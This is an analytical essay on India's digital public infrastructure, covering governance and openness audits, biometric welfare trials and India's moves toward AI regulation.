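Digital infrastructure can also be used to control the officials who work with it. Tech Policy Press' *India’s Digital Infrastructure Is Going Global* describes digital dashboards that let superiors watch work in real time and leave staff less room for judgment. It also argues that the ruling party has used digital platforms to strengthen the executive at the expense of democratic institutions.

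But infrastructure governs only what passes through it. UPI, for example, has no bearing on what people may post on Facebook. India regulates such posts through conventional legal orders, under 2021 rules that require platforms to quickly remove content considered a threat to the country's "sovereignty and integrity". According to Cohen, the Modi government has repeatedly used these rules against posts that criticise it. Bradford's three models cover online speech, privacy, competition, copyright and AI. DPI is an original answer to only some of the problems of governing technology, mainly identity, payments and data sharing, and India handles the rest in ways that look much more familiar.

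### What Bradford has said about India

Cohen describes India as largely absent from Bradford's book, which doesn't argue at any length that the country falls short of being an empire. Bradford later explained that she deliberately kept to three powers because of her "limited bandwidth". Her views on India are known mostly from what she has said since the book.

In October 2023, Hendrix suggested to Anu Bradford that India might be the fourth empire (Hendrix, 2023, *Digital Empires: A Conversation with Anu Bradford*). Bradford replied that India's market was big enough for it to articulate its own vision. But she would not call India a fourth empire "right now", because she did not see its vision, companies, technologies or regulations spreading abroad.

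The following month, an interviewer for Agenda Pública asked Bradford about DPI and India's G20 presidency. She answered, "I don't consider India now to be a fourth digital empire", but called it a rising digital powerhouse, already established in some domains, that was not at the mercy of the other three. She said India borrowed selectively in data law and could develop its own governance models in some areas, but didn't say whether DPI was one of them. She added that many countries lack the technology, skilled people and governing capacity to chart their own way as India does. That is also a problem for India's plans abroad, since its partners would need the same resources.

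Replying to Tuchtfeld and other reviewers in *Digital Empires: A Response to Book Reviews* (2025), Bradford agreed that a more complete account would have spent more time on other countries, and that "exciting developments" in Brazil and India justified a closer look. But she was "not yet prepared to claim" that the two had become digital empires with a global reach comparable to that of the United States, China and the EU. In her speech that October, she still counted three empires and mentioned India only as a country that people include among the "techno-democracies" on some issues. She also said that developing countries seeking digital infrastructure are often left with "China or nothing", which doesn't suggest that she saw India as a major supplier.

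Bradford's doubt has always been about the Indian model's influence abroad. She doesn't deny in any of these statements that India might have a distinct model at home, and she came close to accepting that in her 2023 remarks. So she and Cohen disagree less than the argument over the word "empire" suggests, especially since Cohen called India's empire nascent.

Bradford sounds more encouraging in accounts of an interview at the AI Impact Summit in February 2026. According to both The American Bazaar and a press release, EIN Presswire's *RegulatingAI Podcast with Sanjay Puri featuring Anu Bradford* (2026), she thinks India could replicate the Brussels Effect and offer the world its innovations in DPI. But both accounts paraphrase her on this, and neither quotes her on DPI. They also share whole paragraphs, so they are not independent. The phrase "Delhi Effect" comes from a heading in the press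 release. The quotations from her are about other subjects, such as the behaviour of technology companies and the fragmented European market, and their wording differs between the two accounts. The recording would settle what she said. Puri released it on the *RegulatingAI Podcast* on 24 February as a 20-minute episode called "Regulation Vs Innovation".

Even if the paraphrase is accurate, sharing DPI with willing governments differs from the Brussels Effect. In a true Delhi Effect, companies would apply Indian rules worldwide because they could not afford to leave the Indian market. The Asia Society's *The 13th Asia Roundtable*, an event subtitled "Is India a Digital Empire?", treated this kind of market power as the mark of an empire. India may have enough market power to attempt a Delhi Effect, since Facebook has more subscribers there than in the United States. But it would then be extending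 its influence by regulating foreign companies, as the EU does, which does not require DPI.

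## Do India's systems keep their promises, and can they govern AI?

The case for a fourth model assumes that supporters are roughly right to describe India's systems as open, public in character, and good for people whom banks and officials used to neglect. Researchers have checked the claims about openness and public control against the official record, and economists have tested biometric welfare payments in two large field experiments.

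### What the official record shows

In *Governance, Openness and Security of Digital Public Infrastructure in India*, Trikanad, Katira and colleagues (2026) examined six systems: UPI; DigiLocker; the account aggregators; Aadhaar eKYC, which banks and phone companies use to verify new customers; FASTag, which collects road tolls electronically; and Bharat Connect, a network for paying bills. They conclude that the systems fall short of the Indian government's own claims, as well as the higher hopes of academics and civil society. Their findings cover control, consultation and choice.

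| System | Who runs it | Public consultation | Can people avoid it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FASTag | NPCI and a highways company, both with public and private shareholders | None on record | Only by paying a higher toll |
| Aadhaar eKYC | UIDAI, a statutory authority | None | Hardly, since welfare, phones and finance require it in practice |
| DigiLocker | A division of the IT ministry | Two, both after launch | Mostly, though it is becoming the default in government offices |
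| Account aggregators | Private companies with a central bank licence | One, in 2016 | Yes, though lenders often nudge borrowers into it |
| Bharat Connect | A for-profit subsidiary of NPCI | Before launch | Yes, though many billers use it by default |
| UPI | NPCI | None | In principle, but rarely in daily life |

None of the six now has a forum where the public can take part in decisions. The systems are also less open than the official language suggests. Those that have core software keep it closed, and companies need approval to connect even when the specifications are public. NPCI published the specifications for UPI but has since withdrawn them. SFLC.in's *DPI* describes every layer as largely closed-source, despite India's commitments to free and open-source software.

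A payment network has good reason to vet the companies that connect to it, but it can do that without keeping its specifications secret. Although the G20 definition allows for proprietary software, Trikanad and colleagues point out that the operators restrict even functions they could safely leave open.

The researchers argue that DPI compounds the privacy harms of comparable commercial services. The systems tie people's activity to government-issued identifiers, link records that used to be separate, and gather data where state agencies can access it under broad exemptions. For example, companies use bill payments on Bharat Connect to build credit profiles. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is more favourable about the account aggregators, describing them as the world's most developed example of a system whose intermediary may fetch and forward data but never hold it.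 Both assessments can be right, because this design restrains the intermediary but does much less to restrain the lender who receives the data.

Trikanad and colleagues relied mainly on laws, rules, press notices and official documentation. These sources are good evidence of who owns a system, whether officials consulted the public and whether anyone can read the code, but poor evidence of how often the police look at toll records or how many people have been harmed. The comparison with commercial services is therefore less well supported than the findings on ownership and openness.

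### A label without legal duties

Nobody has to correct these shortcomings, because DPI is not a legal category in India. Rajkotwala and Jadhav distinguish systems such as Aadhaar, which has its own act and authority, from systems that non-profit companies run with state backing but no dedicated law. The second group includes UPI and Digi Yatra, which uses face recognition to check passengers at airports.

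NPCI decides which companies may join UPI and on what terms, while competing with them for customers through its own payment app, BHIM. In 2016 a finance ministry committee found that ten large banks held about three-quarters of NPCI's shares. It recommended wider ownership and a clear separation between running the infrastructure and regulating it. Prashant Reddy and Yogesh Byadwal report in *To Whom is NPCI Accountable?* (The India Forum, 2026) that the shareholders now include 65 banks and financial technology firms, so Rajkotwala and Jadhav slightly overstate the case when they say that nothing came of the recommendations. NPCI still both regulates UPI and competes on it, though this hasn't made BHIM the dominant app.

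Citizens cannot use the Right to Information Act to find out how NPCI makes its decisions. The Act lets them demand records from public authorities, but in 2019 the Central Information Commission ruled that NPCI is not one, because the government owns no shares in it directly, appoints none of its directors and does not run it from day to day. NPCI has also argued in court that it is not part of the state, which would mean people could not enforce their fundamental rights against it.

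Reddy and Byadwal think the commission was wrong because state-owned banks hold most of NPCI's shares and a finance minister had assured Parliament that it would be a public sector corporation. They also cite 8,730 crore rupees (87.3 billion) that the government allocated between 2021 and 2025 to support free digital payments. The ownership argument is strong, but the subsidy argument is weaker because the money was meant for participants in the payment system generally.

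Digi Yatra's problem was that nobody had to check the official account of how it handled passengers' data. The state's airports authority is the largest shareholder, with 26%, in the foundation that manages the system. The government maintained that passengers' data was stored on their phones and shared only with the airports. Rajkotwala and Jadhav write that technical reporting in 2024 alleged that the original app also sent data to Amazon cloud servers associated with Dataevolve, the private company that had built it. The allegation doesn't prove that anyone misused the data, but it contradicts what passengers had been told, and by then the system had reached millions of them. The Delhi High Court is considering whether the foundation or its former vendor owns the software.

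Digi Yatra's chief executive said in 2025 that the platform was seeking "DPI status" so it could expand into hotels, offices and examinations. It is unclear who could grant that status or what duties would come with it.

The Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 addresses some of these issues. It applies to any organisation that decides why and how to process personal data, which the act calls a data fiduciary. The organisation must give people notice, obtain consent where the law requires it, keep the data secure and take responsibility for its contractors. Only organisations the government designates as "significant" must also carry out yearly impact assessments and audits. Running a system that is DPI, or that millions of people use, does not by itself put an organisation in that group. An ordinary data fiduciary does not have to show before launch that its system works as described.

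A statute that defined DPI could impose such duties on any system given that label. But a statute alone would not be enough, because Aadhaar has had its own act since 2016 and its best-documented harms came afterwards.

### Two trials of biometric welfare

The evidence on inclusion starts with a success. *Building State Capacity* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2016) studied biometric smartcards, which were separate from Aadhaar, in a trial covering 157 subdistricts and 19 million people in Andhra Pradesh. Pensioners and workers on a public employment scheme used the cards to collect their money from a local agent, instead of from the official who also reported how much work people had done. A lottery decided which subdistricts got the cards first, and the economists compared them with subdistricts that got the cards two years later.

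Their later review, *Integrating Biometric Authentication in India's Welfare Programs* (2022), reports results from nearly 16,000 household surveys matched to payment records. The wait for wages fell by 29%. Leakage, the share of the money that never reaches the people it is meant for, was 12.7 percentage points lower than the 30.8% in subdistricts without the cards. Weekly earnings from the employment scheme rose by 24% while government spending stayed the same, so the gain came at the expense of corrupt intermediaries. Nine in ten workers who had used the new system preferred it.

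The same economists then studied Jharkhand, a less well-governed state where from 2016 ration shops had to check customers' fingerprints against Aadhaar before handing over subsidised grain. Another lottery, across 132 subdistricts, decided which shops got the machines first. This time leakage stayed at around 20% with or without the machines, because a dealer could check a customer's fingerprint and still give her less grain than she was due. People who had not linked their ration cards to Aadhaar lost about 10% of their benefits, and customers made more wasted trips.

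In July 2017 Jharkhand added a second step, reconciliation. If the machines recorded that a dealer had handed out 70 of his 100 kilograms, the government sent him only 70 the next month. The value of the grain the government sent out fell by 31% in the first month. Muralidharan and colleagues attribute about 70% of that drop to lower leakage, and the rest to grain that legitimate customers lost.

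Jean Drèze and his co-authors, who had studied the same ration system, objected in *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, published by Ideas for India. They note that reconciliation started everywhere at once, so the finding on leakage does not rest on random assignment. The state also charged dealers for grain that had gone missing in earlier months, so the drop looked more like a one-off recovery of old losses than a lasting reduction. They add that cardholders in the areas that got the machines first bore 49% of the cuts over all four months. The state then suspended the policy for almost a year.

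Drèze and his co-authors explain one way people lost out. Before reconciliation, a dealer might still give rice to a widow whose worn fingerprints the machine could not read, since he was not paying for it. Afterwards, any rice he gave her without a successful scan came out of his next delivery.

The two sides agree that fingerprint checks alone brought "pain without gain" in Jharkhand, and disagree only about the second step. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) estimate that 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access at some point during the reforms. The Wire reported that their survey also found that close to 88% of the ration cards the state had deleted belonged to genuine households.

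Biometrics helped in Andhra Pradesh and hurt in Jharkhand, and Muralidharan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to political priorities. Andhra Pradesh wanted to improve service, so it introduced the cards over several years, never made them compulsory and let officials override a failed check. Jharkhand, following national policy, wanted to save money. It put machines in over 90% of shops within six months, when about 23% of beneficiaries had still not linked their cards. Its backup was a code sent by text message, which people without phones could not use.

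Drèze and his co-authors think smartcards are a better technology for ration shops. The Jharkhand trial offers little support for this, since fully online shops did no worse than fully offline ones. The schemes also differed in other ways. For example, wages paid into an account are harder to skim than grain that a dealer weighs out. Two cases aren't enough to separate these causes, but they show that the same kind of identity check can serve opposite aims.

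Problems with Aadhaar appear milder in national surveys than in Jharkhand. In a 2019 survey that the economists review, 2.5% of respondents had lost a key welfare service because of Aadhaar, and 92% were at least somewhat satisfied with it. Aadhaar errors caused 1.5% to lose out on food rations, while 3.2% lost out for other reasons. In India, even these small percentages amount to millions of people, and homeless people were among those most affected.

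Supporters also point to the growth in bank accounts. The Press Information Bureau reports that accounts under the government's scheme for people without bank accounts rose from 147 million in 2015 to 577 million in March 2026. Aadhaar made these accounts easier to open, but the count doesn't show how many people use them or how many would have opened one anyway.

### Whose infrastructure is it?

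Muralidharan and colleagues write that the Supreme Court's 2018 ruling on Aadhaar let the government require it for welfare benefits and income tax, except for children claiming benefits. The ruling barred private companies from requiring Aadhaar for services such as bank accounts. The court also recognised that compulsory checks could exclude people, and that the state needed fallbacks for them.

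The limit on companies' use of Aadhaar did not last long. According to Phenomenal World's *The State and Software Capital* (2025), amendments let them get around the ruling, and by 2021 banks and phone companies were again using Aadhaar on a large scale. A further amendment in January 2025 opened it to private services that promote "ease of living", a phrase that could cover almost anything.

Mila Samdub, a researcher affiliated with Yale Law School, thinks the commercial use was central to the project. In *Reconstructing the “Indian model” of Networked Digitality*, he describes Indian DPI as protectionist platforms that let domestic technology firms practise "predatory inclusion" while strengthening an authoritarian state. The Phenomenal World essay makes nearly the same argument, so it adds detail to his case but not independent support.

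The essay's history begins around 2010, when multinationals were hiring away the best staff of India's software exporters and cloud computing was shrinking demand for the exporters' services. Some entrepreneurs turned to the home market, and the volunteers at iSPIRT promoted government systems as a cheap way to reach it. Reliance Jio, a phone company that verified customers through Aadhaar, signed up as many as a million people a day. In November 2016 the government abolished banknotes that made up 86% of the currency by value, and within two months the volume of digital payments had grown sixfold. Meanwhile, new intermediaries sold access to Aadhaar, and iSPIRT insiders ran or funded many of them, which is hard to reconcile with the group's pledge to keep its members' commercial interests out of its policy work.

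Defenders point to UPI's low cost, its scale and the competition it allows. According to a report described by DT Next, UPI is free for consumers and open to every bank and financial technology firm. Taxpayers bear part of the cost, but the amount per payment is small. UPI handled more than 185 billion payments in the financial year 2024–25 (Artha Global, 2025), so even if all 8,730 crore rupees of support had gone on that year's payments, it would have come to less than half a rupee each. CSIS's *Ten Years of UPI* also credits the system with making payments more efficient while preserving choice, but warns that it turns everyday payments into a growing record of behaviour without adequate safeguards.

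Samdub's argument explains why the state opened its systems to companies better than it explains which companies succeeded. The two leading UPI apps have American owners or backers, which is odd for a protectionist platform. He also overstated the evidence when he told Hendrix (2023), in *Unpacking the Bangalore Ideology*, that a major study had found negligible effects on welfare corruption. That claim fits the results of the randomised stage in Jharkhand, but not those of the smartcards in Andhra Pradesh.

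The defenders' point about competition is also incomplete. Apps compete on UPI, but Reddy and Byadwal note that the Reserve Bank has not let other payment systems compete with UPI itself. In *Why Digital Public Infrastructures*, Samdub identifies the role of the public as the missing piece. His argument is better supported, since none of the six systems has a public forum.

### Risks inside models built abroad

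AI policy has a similar gap between official principles and legal duties. The Guidelines of November 2025 are recommendations, so a company that ignores them breaks no law. *The door is open* (2026), an opinion article in the Hindustan Times, urged India to shape AI safety through legislation. The government has answered that existing law already applies. Using a deepfake to defraud someone is still fraud, and a company that trains a model on personal data must still obey the data protection act.

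That is a reasonable answer for familiar harms, which a court can recognise and punish, but it is less convincing when the aim is to prevent harm. The data protection act doesn't require a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it, just as it didn't require anyone to check Digi Yatra's data flows.

Shared infrastructure could help govern AI. Suppose a crop-loan service on the language platform Bhashini uses an American model to answer farmers' questions. The platform's operator could refuse to connect the model unless it passes tests in Telugu, log its answers once it is connected, and disconnect it if it starts to misstate the loan rules. NPCI has comparable power over payment apps. The government could also make safety tests a condition of subsidised GPU time.

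None of this applies to a model that someone in India uses directly through a website. If the model can find security flaws in a bank's software, an attacker doesn't need Bhashini's permission to use it. Controls on the supply of Indian data also wouldn't change what the model can do if its developer trained it abroad on other data. India could require tests before companies sell powerful models there, but that would be European-style market regulation, and it would do little about open-weight models that people have already downloaded.

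DPI also gives attackers larger targets. Reddy and Byadwal warn that a serious breach or outage at NPCI could severely harm India's whole financial system. Trikanad and colleagues found that operators' security boundaries include the core systems but not the outside companies that connect to them, although most real breaches happen through those companies. Attackers with capable AI tools would probably target those companies first.

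In the autumn of 2026 the government began to move away from the position in the Guidelines that India did not yet need an AI law. On 8 October Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics and IT minister, promised a consultation paper on AI regulation within a month, with a focus on safety and deepfakes. He said that legislation alone could not govern AI, called for "a techno-legal solution" and wanted industry to take the primary responsibility, according to IANS's *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026). On 23 October he said that the risks now warranted a law, according to EconoTimes' *India Plans Public Consultation on AI Law in Coming Weeks* (2026).

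Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) argued that spreading the use of AI and managing the consequences is more urgent for India than frontier models, because India is not yet pushing the frontier. But the ministry has had to take account of the frontier anyway. On 6 December, Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* (2026) reported that the paper was four weeks overdue. The ministry's reference to advanced models may mean that it wants the paper to cover more than deepfakes, or it may just be an excuse for missing the deadline.
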